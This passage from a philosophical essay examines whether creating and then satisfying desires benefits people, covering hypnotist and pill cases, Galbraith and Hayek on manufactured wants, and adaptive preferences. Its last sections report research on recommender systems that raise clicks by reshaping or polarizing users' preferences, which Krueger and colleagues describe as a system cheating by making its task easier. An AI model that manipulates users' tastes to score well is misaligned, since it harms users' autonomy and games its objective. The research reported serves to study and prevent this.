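If he goes ahead with the hypnosis, the book makes a difference of 2 points, whether her brother orders it beforehand or a friend buys it afterward, so both tests are passed. The hypnosis makes no difference, because Nora would have scored just as well with the book and no hypnosis. If he leaves her alone, the desire never counts, and giving it to her would not have helped.

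The bottom row is awkward for the reactive view. If the hypnotist does act, then a life in which he had left Nora alone and given her nothing would have scored −1, because she actually wants the book and doesn't have it in that life. So he has apparently done better by her by hypnotizing her and giving her the book than he would have by leaving her alone. Dietz makes the related point that, before deciding, the hypnotist knows Nora will receive a benefit if he creates the desire and won't if he doesn't. She also ends up with a benefit that other people, who haven't been hypnotized, don't get. These results are close to what the reactive view was supposed to deny.

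The view in the second row is no better, because it implies that the book would have benefited Nora even if nobody had hypnotized her and she had never wanted it. The philosopher Eden Lin has pointed out that, on such a view, a person could count as well off in a world that frustrates every desire she has there, as long as it satisfies the desires she has in the actual world.

An actualist can reply that we often judge imaginary lives by our actual concerns. A mother may be horrified at the thought of a life in which she stopped loving her children, even though she would not mind while living it. We do judge lives this way, but her horror shows what she now has reason to hope for and is only weak evidence of how well off she would be in that other life.

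### Counting only present desires

A theory could instead count only what Nora wants at the moment of judgment. Before the hypnosis she doesn't want the book, so the hypnotist cannot benefit her by making her want it. Afterward she does want it, so getting it is good for her. The theory gives the third verdict and passes the post-acquisition test.

One problem is that the theory implies Nora's brother is not benefiting her when he orders the book, because she has no desire for it that day. Saving for retirement raises a similar difficulty. It seems good for a person to put money aside if she will want it later, even if she doesn't care about that now. Dietz adds that the theory has trouble with self-sacrifice. A woman who willingly gives up her career to nurse her father is doing what she most wants to do, so it is hard to say on this theory that she gives up any of her own good. The theory's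 verdicts also change over time. The claim that the book makes Nora's life as a whole go better can be false on Monday and true on Wednesday, even with every event in her life held fixed.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a more careful version, on which a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything they could do. In *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, Heathwood (2024) uses this version in a reply to Dale Dorsey. It helps with the savings example, since most people who vividly imagine being old and poor will want to avoid it.

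It may help the brother too. If Nora imagined all the possible outcomes, she might now prefer getting the book after the hypnosis to going without it, and prefer being left alone to either, which would make all three verdicts right. But this works only because she happens to care now about desires she doesn't yet have. If she were too young, too carefree or too unhappy to care, her brother's order would again not count as helping her, though it seems to help her just as much.

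Heathwood does not accept Sidgwick's version, but he uses it to address the case of Faith, the pilot who could take a pill instead of becoming an astronaut. Faith now wants the astronaut's life more, so on this version that life would be better for her. One can therefore say that she should refuse the pill and still hold that prudence always recommends what is best for a person. Dorsey gives up that claim about prudence, as discussed below.

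### Counting what people would want on reflection

Sidgwick's version, like those of many desire theorists, replaces what people want with what they would want if they knew more. *Two Ways to Satisfy* quotes Richard Arneson's description of ideal preferences as those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors of reasoning. One might hope that a desire implanted by a hypnotist would not survive such deliberation.

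Dietz's answer depends on whose reflection counts. If it is Nora's before the hypnosis, she will probably see no reason to want the book, and the theory will exclude the desire. But the desire is excluded because the reflection is that of her present self, not because the reflection is calm and informed, so the theory has the same problems as one that counts only present desires.

If the reflections of Nora's later self also count, the created desire counts again. After the hypnosis, she could learn everything about the poem and the hypnotist, think it over calmly, and still want a copy, because her desire doesn't rest on a factual mistake. A thorough hypnotist could even make reflection strengthen the desire.

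Some people would surely disown such a desire once they learned where it came from. If Nora is one of them but still wants the book, the theory implies that getting it does her no good, so the theory fails the post-acquisition test. Idealization therefore counts too much or too little, depending on how she happens to react.

A milder proposal would give new desires less weight instead of none. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, argues for something like this on other grounds. If a desire's weight depends on its strength when it is satisfied, an enraged driver may benefit more from shouting at another motorist than from finishing a book he has moderately wanted to write for years. One can reply that such urges only feel strong. A desire's strength can differ from the strength of the feeling, since someone who has forgotten that she wants to pay off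 her credit card still wants to but feels nothing. With this distinction, the problem arises less often, but it still arises. Mariqueo-Russell concludes that a desire's weight should depend on its average strength and on how long the person has it.

Suppose, for illustration, that we multiply a desire's strength by its duration in years. If Nora's desire has a strength of 9 and fades after a month, its weight is 9 × 1/12 = 0.75, while a desire of strength 4 that she has had for ten years has a weight of 40. The book still benefits her a little, so this weighting passes both tests, and the hypnosis is hardly worth the trouble. But if the desire lasts for thirty years, its weight is 270. Stability therefore explains some of our unease about sudden, implanted whims, but none of our unease about a pill like Faith's, whose effects are permanent.

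### Leaving out desires that depend on one's own choice

The last theory of well-being that Dietz considers is one he constructs himself. It starts from a difference between the hypnotist and the brother, which is that only the hypnotist decides whether Nora will want the book. Timing doesn't distinguish them, because both act before she wants it.

Dietz therefore proposes that satisfying a desire benefits a person, from the perspective of a given evaluator at a given time, only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that evaluator does at that time. He calls this choice-relative desire satisfactionism. Applied to Nora, it gives these results:

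| Evaluator | Does the desire depend on what they do now? | Does getting the book benefit Nora? |
|---|---|---|
| The hypnotist, before he acts | Yes | No |
| The brother, at the same moment | No | Yes |
| The hypnotist, afterward | No | Yes |
| Nora, who has no say in the matter | No | Yes |

The hypnotist does not benefit Nora by creating the desire. Her brother helps her by ordering the book, and once she has the desire, the hypnotist helps her by giving her the book. These are the three verdicts that seemed hard to combine.

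A drawback of this view is that nobody has a level of well-being except relative to some person. Nora has one level relative to the hypnotist and another relative to her brother. Because people differ in their power to change what others want, and that power changes over time, two people could agree on every fact about a life, disagree about whether it is going well or badly, and both be right. Most of us assume that how well off someone is depends on her life and not on who is judging it.

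The table shows a worse problem. The brother counts the desire, so he should conclude that the hypnotist's plan will do his sister good. The hypnotist should agree when he looks back on it, and if Nora knows what is coming and can't prevent it, she should welcome it too. Only the hypnotist, and only while he is deciding, should think it does her no good. Dietz calls this a weird kind of paternalism, because what the hypnotist should regard as good for Nora can conflict with what she correctly regards as good for herself. People adopted the reactive view to keep a person's good from being alien to her, but here it has the opposite effect.

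Excluding every desire that depends on someone's choice would not work. It would imply that the brother could no longer help Nora by ordering the book. It would also leave hardly any desires, since nearly all of them depend on someone's choices, if only those of parents and teachers.

A defender also has to decide how to treat frustration, which Dietz's principle doesn't cover. Suppose the hypnotist makes Nora want a manuscript that burned centuries ago. If he may disregard her frustration as well as her satisfaction, because the desire depends on him, then from his perspective he does her no harm. To avoid this, the defender has to count the frustration of such desires against the hypnotist but give him no credit for satisfying them. The hypnotist would then have to treat the desires he creates as they are treated in Singer's ledger, though other people could still count Nora's satisfactions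 as gains.

### Dorsey's move from well-being to reasons

Relativity is much less troubling in a theory about what people have reason to do, because reasons already belong to particular agents at particular times. It is not odd to say that the hypnotist has no reason to make Nora want the book, but that if he does so anyway, he then has a reason to give it to her.

Dorsey takes this approach when he argues, in the case of Faith, that reasons of self-interest come only from what a person wants independently of the choice she is making. He grants that new satisfied desires raise a person's overall well-being, or "welfare score." But he thinks our reasons come from the particular things that are good for us, which he identifies with the objects we want. Dietz notes that one could extend the account to reasons for benefiting others, an extension needed to cover the case of Nora.

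Heathwood explains why Dorsey needs the word "independently." Dorsey thinks past and future desires bear on our reasons as much as present ones, so he can't appeal only to what Faith wants today. If she takes the pill, she will spend the rest of her life wanting to be a pilot, and all those later desires will favor having taken it. Dorsey objects that if something would become a reason for an act only because one performed the act, it does not count in the act's favor beforehand.

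Heathwood tests this by replacing the pill with ordinary thought. Suppose Faith prefers to be an astronaut but would prefer to stay a pilot if she thought a little more. Her new preference would again depend on what she chose to do, so Dorsey's principle implies that she has more reason to become an astronaut now than to keep thinking. That seems wrong, and some people will feel that it is prudent to think more.

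He then gives a case without other features that may bias us against the pilot's life, such as the length of Faith's ambition and the impression that going into space is the greater achievement. Riesen has to paint his new house white or gray. He prefers white now but would prefer gray if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever color he picks. As far as his own good is concerned, it doesn't matter what he does, but by Dorsey's principle it would be a mistake to keep thinking.

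One possible reply is that reflection is how people discover what they want, while a pill only changes what they want. Heathwood tries to block this reply by stipulating that Riesen already imagines each color fully and that Faith already has all the relevant information. Dorsey might do better to say that a case about the color of a house is too trivial to guide our judgment about an ambition. Heathwood removed the features that might bias us, but this also removed most of what made the choice matter.

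His last case is harder to dismiss. Steven is severely depressed, and either of two drugs would cure him completely. Drug C would also make him prefer cold weather, and Drug W would make him prefer warm weather. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. He doesn't now care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should obviously take Drug C. Dorsey's principle can't explain why, because Steven will want cold weather only if he takes that drug. Sidgwick's version of the present-desire theory also has trouble explaining this, unless vividly imagining the two futures would change what Steven now cares about.

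Antifrustrationism correctly implies that Drug C is better for Steven, since Drug W would leave him with a lifelong frustrated preference and Drug C would not. The case shows that we cannot disregard the desires our choices create, but it doesn't show that satisfying them is a gain. To test whether it is, we would need a third drug that cured Steven and left him indifferent to the weather. On the proactive view, which counts new satisfied desires as benefits, Drug C would be better than the third drug. Fehige would rank them equally. Neither answer is nearly as obvious as the choice between C and W.

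Dorsey's account also separates prudence from well-being, since it can advise people against what would make them best off. He defends this with a case adapted from Arneson. An athlete can pursue his dream of Olympic-quality achievement, with mixed success, or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he will easily manage. Dorsey grants that the pill might make the athlete better off, but thinks it would be "a terrible tragedy" for him to settle for shuffleboard, however much better off he would be.

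Dietz agrees that the athlete has reason to refuse the pill, but he objects that Dorsey needs us to believe both that the athlete should refuse it and that it would make him better off. Anyone who finds the pill tragic surely thinks it would make the athlete worse off. The case therefore supports a reactive theory of well-being, if someone can state one. If nobody can, and the pill would improve the athlete's life, we no longer have grounds for saying that he has a self-interested reason to refuse it.

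This is a strong objection, and the two judgments go together naturally. In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules counts Arneson's original pill as a harm to a man who prefers his present attachments, and also thinks that such a man shouldn't take it. If the man cares more about gaining well-being as such, St. Jules would let him decide. But this judges the pill by what the man wants beforehand, and Steven's case shows that people's earlier desires cannot always settle the matter.

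Dorsey could stop talking about overall well-being and talk only about reasons. Dietz doubts this is possible, because Dorsey defines prudential reasons as those that concern a person's well-being. Dorsey would also have to give up the everyday thought that some people are doing well and others badly.

There may be other reasons to leave people's desires alone. *Two Ways to Satisfy* considers the rule that we should try to satisfy people's existing preferences, and change them only if that is impossible. The rule gives a sensible answer in the case of the tone-deaf teenager, but the paper finds no basis for it in preference satisfaction alone. Its appeal seems to come from autonomy, or from the idea that people should shape their own preferences. Dietz likewise allows that, even if the proactive view is correct about well-being, the athlete may have reason to be true to himself, and someone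 in the hypnotist's position may have reason to respect Nora's autonomy.

Enough good from a new desire could outweigh such reasons. They are weakest when the desire doesn't interfere with anything the person already cares about. If Nora were happy to be hypnotized, and wanting the book didn't get in the way of anything else in her life, it would be hard on this account to deny that the hypnotist had done her a small kindness.

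## Whether the origin of a desire affects its worth

Several of the theories that deny value to created desires would work better if they distinguished implanted desires from ordinary ones. The obvious way to try is by how the desires arose, and the best-known attempt comes from economics.

### Wants that production creates

John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, argues that if making goods also makes people want them, their wanting the goods doesn't show that the goods were worth making. He was responding to economists, who usually justified the urgency of producing more goods in rich societies by saying that nobody can prove that wants become less urgent as people grow richer. Galbraith grants that this is hard to refute, since nobody can show for certain that hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbor's new car. But he thinks it justifies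 more production only if people's wants are their own to begin with.

Galbraith imagines a man attacked every morning by demons that give him a passion for silk shirts one day and for chamber pots another. We should applaud any effort to find him these things, however odd they are. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might wonder whether the solution was "more goods or fewer demons."

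Galbraith objects to wants that are produced by the same process that satisfies them. This can happen through emulation, as when one family's car makes the neighbors want one, or through advertising, whose total cost he put at about $110 billion for 1987 in a later edition. He called this the dependence effect, and concluded that we can't assume people are better off when production is higher. He doesn't object to strange wants, or to every want that comes from outside a person. According to a short Econlib biography, he saw an admirable case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins, although many readers thought he was attacking conspicuous consumption.

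That conclusion needs a further assumption. On the simplest desire theory, a company that creates a hundred wants of strength 1 and satisfies them all has added 100 units of well-being. Galbraith says that such production only fills a void it has itself created. This is Singer's ledger applied to a whole economy, with a total of 0. The dependence effect therefore matters only if the proactive view is already false, so it doesn't refute that view.

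Galbraith also argues that created wants can't be very strong. Nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so if people want a product only after an expensive campaign, they can't need it much. But the need for a campaign is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments run campaigns to persuade people to get vaccinated, and a lack of spontaneous demand for a vaccine is a poor guide to how much it would benefit them.

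### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek answered Galbraith three years later in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961). He accepts that most wants would not exist without production, but rejects the inference that they are therefore unimportant. Our innate wants are probably only for food, shelter and sex, and we learn the rest by seeing other people enjoy things. If learned wants were unimportant, literature would have little value, because nobody wants novels until somebody has written some. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help, but few people think a love of poetry is worthless because a teacher produced it.

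Hayek answers the point about emulation separately, recalling Europeans who went short of food to keep up a respectable appearance. Their spending may have been misguided, but they still needed the food, so it didn't show that they had more income than they could use wisely.

Hayek's example of literature shows that something can be well worth having even if its production created the want for it, but not that the want is what makes it worth having. Hayek says that people want the products of civilization because of feelings they would not otherwise know. If a novel is good for its readers because of what it is like to read it, their wanting it doesn't have to justify it. A pure desire theorist can't say this, and has to claim that the new want and its satisfaction are themselves a gain. So the example supports the proactive view only for someone who already thinks that only satisfied desire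 is good for people.

Hayek also complains that Galbraith's wording blurs influence and control. Every producer tries to shape what people want, but it competes with other producers and with the example of other consumers, so no producer decides what anybody will want. Hayek concedes that if a producer could deliberately decide what people want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

This makes part of the dispute a question of fact. Galbraith wrote in 1967 that General Motors, which then made about half of American cars, could more or less decree what shape a car should be. According to Econlib, the company's market share had fallen by 2005 to less than half of what it had been. That is good evidence that size alone doesn't let a company dictate taste for decades. It is weaker evidence about a seller that works on one customer at a time and sees immediately whether it has succeeded.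 In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that an economy with very capable AI could contain systems highly effective at satisfying wants they help create, which comes close to the case Hayek conceded.

Hayek's reply doesn't refute a narrower version of Galbraith's claim, which is that a seller who creates a want for its own product can't use that want to justify creating it. Galbraith compares economists who overlook this to a humanitarian who raises money for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking people down with his car to keep the beds full. The injured do need the beds, and it would be cruel to refuse them because of how they were hurt, but their need doesn't justify injuring them. Teachers of poetry have a better defense, because they can explain what is good about poetry without citing their pupils' new desire for it.

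### Five desires with different histories

The narrower claim is about what a want can justify. A bolder claim is that desires with a bad origin count for less, or for nothing, in how well a person's life goes. Anyone who makes this claim has to say what a bad origin is, and five cases make a useful test:

- A pupil loves poetry because of an enthusiastic teacher.
- A student came to like black coffee because there was never any milk in his apartment.
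- Nora wants her book because of the hypnotist.
- A viewer with insomnia wants a gadget because of a television advertisement.
- A smoker who took up cigarettes with friends now craves them because of the nicotine.

Most people would accept the pupil's and the student's desires, be suspicious of Nora's and the smoker's, and say that the advertising case depends on the details. The table shows which desires would be suspect under each proposed mark of a bad origin.

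| Proposed mark of a bad origin | Poetry | Coffee | Hypnosis | Advertising | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone set out to arouse the desire | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The desire adapted to a lack of options | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The cause works only if it stays hidden | No | No | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| The person disowns the desire or its cause | No | No | Depends on Nora | Depends on the viewer | Often |
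| Something altered the person to suit the object | Arguably | Arguably | Yes | Arguably | Yes |

### Artificial arousal

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) describes a viewer with insomnia who wants a Flowbee, a device for cutting hair with a vacuum cleaner, only because an infomercial persuaded him in his sleepless state. It may seem that getting one would do him no good.

Heathwood tries to explain this reaction while holding that the satisfaction of any desire is good in itself for the person who has it. The viewer will probably lose interest when the parcel arrives. On Heathwood's theory, a desire is satisfied only if the person still has it when they get its object, so a viewer who has lost interest gains nothing. Or he may still want the device but have gone over his budget to buy it. If the purchase satisfies a desire of strength 3 and frustrates others with a total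 strength of 8, he is worse off overall. But if he is glad to have the device and stays glad, Heathwood thinks that it benefits him and that denying this would be paternalistic.

One might object that the viewer doesn't really want the device, or that the desire conflicts with his true self. Heathwood replies that this can only mean the desire conflicts with many of the viewer's other desires, so satisfying it would again be bad for him on balance. This reply covers most infomercials but not very thorough manipulation. If a hypnotist also removed all the conflicting desires, no conflict would remain, yet many people would think the manipulation was now worse.

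Heathwood is still right that a desire isn't defective just because someone aroused it deliberately. The teacher aroused the pupil's love of poetry just as deliberately as the advertiser aroused the desire for the Flowbee. To treat them differently, we have to point to their methods, their motives or the things they made people want.

Heathwood doesn't think the quality of what someone desires matters either. He imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the Muzak and the other listening to a Mozart concerto on headphones. He thinks that if they want their music equally strongly, they are equally well off. A taste for Mozart usually serves people better, because it tends to be stronger and to last longer. But people who will never be able to afford the symphony may be better off keeping their taste for Muzak. This is sensible advice, but it resembles a process that worries many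 philosophers, in which people come to want only what they can get.

### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides they are too green to eat. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name, to raise a problem for utilitarians. If only satisfied wants matter, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and asks how they could justify the arrangement that produced them.

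This resembles the part of Galbraith's argument that survives Hayek's reply, except that Galbraith's consumers acquire wants that somebody is ready to satisfy, while the fox loses one that he can't satisfy. In both cases, a preference can't justify whatever caused it, but that doesn't settle how well off anyone is. Grapes would do the fox little good if he has completely lost his taste for them, though he may still have a complaint against anyone who put them out of his reach.

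Adaptation is little help in identifying suspect desires among those people create in each other. In the table it applies only to the student's taste for black coffee, which worries nobody. Elster also wanted to exempt character planning, in which people see what is out of reach and deliberately learn to want something else. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds that none of Elster's ways of distinguishing it from sour grapes works. Elster calls sour grapes a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. Sour grapes is unconscious, but so is the way people come to want food or sleep, which threatens nobody's autonomy. Elster also suggests that in character planning, people's desires about their own desires shape what they want, but those desires can themselves have a bad origin.

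### Causes that have to stay hidden

Colburn thinks the problem with sour grapes is that it works only while the person is unaware of it. He calls an influence covert if it would stop explaining a person's desire once the person knew about it. Once the fox realizes that he dislikes the grapes only because they are out of reach, he can't go on disliking them for that reason.

Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. If someone says she plays the harp because playing well is worthwhile, other people will usually give the same explanation. If a brainwashed cult member says she joined because she saw the light, that doesn't explain why she did, and Colburn concludes that she has not decided for herself.

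Philosophers disagree about how much advertising works in this way. Arrington, in *Advertising and behavior control* (1982), argues that advertising neither inherently nor frequently violates consumers' autonomy. Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), replies that persuasive advertising manipulates people without their knowledge and leaves them no chance to decide. Colburn borrows two of Crisp's examples. In one, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience wants ice cream at the interval. In the other, a cosmetics brand called Pongo Peach sells because its advertisements link it to the buyer's unconscious desire for adventure. People would just laugh at an advertisement that openly recommended the brand to anyone with a sense of adventure.

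These examples fit advertisements that depend on mood and association, but not an infomercial that shows a gadget cutting hair and gives its price, because the viewer can know exactly what persuaded him and still want the gadget.

Addiction is a bigger problem for Colburn's test. A smoker may know a great deal about what nicotine does to the brain and still crave cigarettes as much as ever, so a hidden cause can't be what is wrong with the desire. The test gives better results for the pupil, who can know that her teacher's enthusiasm explains her love of poetry without loving it any less, and for the student, who can know about the missing milk and still like his coffee black. But Colburn says that adaptation is always covert, which seems right about the fox but not about the student.

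It is also unclear what happens when Nora learns about the hypnotist. Colburn says that when members of the cinema audience learn about the hidden frames, they will either find other reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire, which then becomes an unwanted craving. But Nora could know about the hypnotist and still want the book without having any other reason to want it, just as most people who like chocolate can't give a reason for liking it. If her desire is then acceptable, a hypnotist could make the desires he implants acceptable by telling his subjects afterwards what he had done, and few critics of implanted desires would be satisfied with that.

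### Desires that people disown

An older account of autonomy, which Arrington and Crisp both use, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Harry Frankfurt introduced this idea, and Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's ordinary, first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. This account fits addiction well, since many smokers want a cigarette and also want not to want it. It also explains why some hypnosis is harmless, since a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove the craving welcomes both the method and the result.

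The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected to Dworkin's account with the case of a woman whose upbringing has taught her to value obedience to her husband. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and even more strongly wants not to have such disobedient desires. Dworkin's account favors her wish to be obedient, but her dislike of washing the dishes seems more truly her own. Colburn thinks the example works because we suspect that her higher-order desire comes from brainwashing, or from having few options in a chauvinistic society. Asking whether she approves of that desire too would only move the question up a level.

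A related test is whether the person would reject the cause of the desire, which is different from rejecting the desire. Suppose a woman loves being a surgeon and then discovers that her father paid a teacher to push her toward medicine. She may be furious about what he did and still love surgery. It would be strange to conclude from her anger that her career had never done her any good.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about how their preferences change. It argues that we should prefer mechanisms that engage our capacity for reflective choice and serve our interests. Preferences like these are a good reason not to use a method on someone who objects to it. But if the method has already worked, we can't tell from them how much the resulting desire is worth. They also have origins, so Friedman's objection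 applies to them too.

### A person made to suit a good

Rosati's idea that a person's good must suit her belongs to internalism about a person's good, which is roughly the view that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. If any means of making her care is allowed, this requirement rules out very little, since brain surgery might make anyone care about anything. Rosati's contrast therefore needs a limit on how the person comes to care. A natural suggestion is that a good suits her if she could come to care about it in ordinary ways, without anyone rebuilding her to match it.

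This seems to explain the difference between the teacher and the hypnotist, because the teacher develops a capacity the pupil already has. But Nora might also have come to want her book after a good lecture on medieval poetry. If being able to acquire the desire in an ordinary way is enough, then the book suits her, and hypnosis was only a quicker way to the same desire. But if it matters how she actually came to want the book, then the objection is to the hypnosis, not to a lack of fit between Nora and the book.

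The idea of fit also doesn't settle whether the book has to suit Nora as she was before the hypnosis or as she is afterward. Theories based on present desires and theories based on reflection had the same problem.

The idea of fit is more convincing when a person's desires change drastically. Arneson's pill replaces nearly everything a man loves, so hardly anything of him is left for the new goods to suit. The idea is less convincing in Nora's case, because she has only added one book to her list and is otherwise the same person.

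### Dewey on appraisal

John Dewey offers a way to take the origins of desires seriously without dividing those origins into good and bad. In *The Construction of Good*, a chapter of his book *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he accepts that values are connected with desire and enjoyment, but objects that theories that simply equate values with enjoyments ignore how an enjoyment came about. He distinguishes reporting the fact that people desire something from judging it desirable, which means judging that it "will do" and includes predicting that it will continue to serve. Dewey calls a liking casual if we have it without knowing how it arises or what it leads to. He thinks a liking has a claim on our conduct only after we have examined its causes and consequences.

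On this view, the origin of a desire is evidence about it, because it often indicates how long the desire will last and how it will affect the rest of a person's life. This helps explain why origins seem to matter. A smoker knows what causes the craving and can reject the craving because of its effects. The viewer may notice that he buys gadgets when he can't sleep and that most of them end up in a cupboard, so he learns to wait until morning. The pupil finds poetry more rewarding the more she reads. Nora can examine her desire and may decide that it is odd but harmless. These verdicts are closer to what most people think than those in any row of the table.

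Dewey's disagreement with James and Perry is partly about words, and he says it is a minor matter whether we reserve the term "value" for what survives appraisal. But he and James also disagree in substance, because James thinks a desire makes a claim simply by existing, while Dewey thinks an unexamined liking makes none. Dewey's position seems too strict as an account of what benefits people, since a baby who can't appraise anything still seems better off with the rattle it wants. But he was mainly concerned with how to direct conduct, and adults deciding what to pursue can hardly do without some appraisal.

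We have to appraise a desire by the person's other tastes, and someone may have shaped those too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, Dewey tests value judgments by whether living by them gives more satisfactory results, and he recognizes no fixed standard outside human conduct. If a manipulator also changed what his victim found satisfactory, the new desire would pass her test. Dewey's best reply is that the test includes the consequences for everyone, so other people may notice what she can't.

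### After the desire exists

All of these proposals face the difficulty behind Dietz's post-acquisition test: once somebody has a desire, it seems worth satisfying, however it arose. Suppose there is only one copy of the book Nora wants, and a colleague wants it too. His desire came from a lecture, but it is just as strong as hers and will last just as long, and they would enjoy the book equally. If Nora's desire were worth less because it was implanted, her friends would have a reason to give the book to the colleague. Some people may feel slightly inclined to do that, but hardly anyone would say that the book would do Nora no good.

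Giving implanted desires a reduced weight doesn't help. If Nora's desire has a strength of 6 and we count it at half, the book is worth 3 to her, so hypnotizing her and then giving her the book still benefits her by 3. Reducing the weight to zero would remove that benefit, but the theory would then fail both of Dietz's tests. Singer's ledger avoids both problems, but it treats all desires alike, whatever their origin.

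Perhaps, then, the origin of a desire matters mainly to our judgment of whoever caused it. People can object to what the hypnotist did, and refuse to let him cite Nora's gratitude in his defense, while agreeing that she should have her book. We would then need to decide which ways of changing what people want are legitimate.

### Legitimate changes of preference

Designers of AI systems that learn from people's preferences face this question in practice. In the easier case, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), preferences change because people learn new facts or discover what they wanted all along, and the later preferences are better informed. But values can also change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience, and the later preferences are then no more rational than the earlier ones. To avoid manipulating people, a designer would have to say which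 of these changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that when people's moral judgments vary over time, whether a system should follow the change or treat it as noise depends on the mechanism behind it.

Judging a desire by its origin requires knowing the mechanism that produced it, but that is often not enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) cites a list of sources of preference change that includes habit, satiation, maturation, conditioning and social influence. Habit produces both good pianists and heavy smokers, and both teachers and cults rely on social influence.

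*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, uses working criteria to identify users who adopted values from the AI that were not their own. It doesn't count users who reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feel that the new view is authentically theirs. Nor does it count users who regret an action only because it turned out badly, or whose doubts about their values have nothing to do with the chatbot. The feeling of authenticity is the weakest part of this test, because a very successful manipulation would produce it too. Reflection is better evidence, since a conversation may show whether the user questioned what the chatbot said.

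Legislators have considered both origins and results. *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that the 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behavior in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. That wording would have allowed a hidden influence that harmed nobody, which is roughly what follows from Dewey's approach in Nora's case.

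A simpler proposal is to treat freedom from manipulation as one more preference and weigh it against the others. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) argues that this works only if people's preferences are already stable, informed and free of manipulation, because autonomy is also a condition under which preferences form. Otherwise, a system could weaken a user's wish to make up her own mind and then score well for satisfying her remaining preferences.

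## How a learning system can gain by changing what people want

A recommender system can change its users' preferences even though nobody designed it to, because training rewards it for clicks and people sometimes click more after their tastes have changed.

### Two ways to get more clicks

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*. He argues that a system trained to maximize clicks can do better by making people's preferences more predictable than by just showing them what they already like, since it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. He thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system would gain by pushing users toward the extremes. He allows that some articles might reliably appeal to committed centrists, but finds it hard to imagine what they would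 be about.

Suppose Lena wants chess clips on half of her evenings and cooking clips on the other half. A feed that can't predict which she wants gets about 50 clicks for every 100 clips it shows her. It could raise this to 90 by learning to predict her mood from the time of day and her recent searches. Or it could show her so much chess that she loses interest in cooking and wants chess on 90 evenings out of 100, and then show her only chess. Both methods produce the same number of clicks, so a system trained on clicks alone has no incentive to favor the one its designers intended.

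*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in the data a system receives that its own behavior causes. A feed can cause such a shift by changing what a user likes, as with Lena, or by changing who uses it. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which improves its predictions because the remaining readers are easier to predict. These shifts aren't always bad. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data whenever a warning prevents one, as it is meant to. But in a case like news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues regard the shift as a form of cheating, because the system has made its task easier instead of getting better at it.

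If showing Lena chess on her cooking evenings leads to more clicks over the following weeks, and training counts those clicks, the policy will move toward showing her chess on those evenings. This can happen without the system having any plan to manipulate anyone.

A system can also change people's tastes without gaining anything by it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyzes a common type of algorithm that estimates what each user likes, updates the estimate after every recommendation, and treats the user's tastes as fixed. In the paper's model, users' preferences drift toward whatever they are shown, so the algorithm keeps changing the tastes it is estimating. The more often it recommends the items it currently rates highest, instead of trying others, the more it can polarize its users. So even if a recommender has changed people's tastes,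 we can't conclude that its objective favored changing them.

Russell goes well beyond describing the mechanism and lists the resurgence of fascism among its consequences, along with, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted his argument, called it bold and surprising, and asked whether there is evidence that recommender systems are changing people's preferences. That is a fair question about the historical claim, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the answer, because an objective can favor changing people's tastes even if no system has yet become good at doing so.

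### Incentives that are present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behavior is present to the extent that the behavior would improve the system's score. The incentive is revealed to a system if, with enough capacity and training, the system would learn the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

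A recommender system, for example, has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic system, which counts only the next click, may never learn to act on this incentive, because the benefit appears only later, when those users have gone. Even a system to which the incentive is revealed may not pursue it, because working out which recommendations drive people away may be too hard, or there may be easier ways to raise the score.

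Machine learning developers commonly hide incentives from models. A model would score better on a test if it had memorized the answers, so developers keep the test questions out of the training data. The incentive to memorize is still there, and the model would respond to it if somebody included the questions by mistake. Krueger and colleagues worry that many recommenders likewise behave well only because their training method happens to hide an incentive, and that engineers who don't realize this may change the method and expose the incentive.

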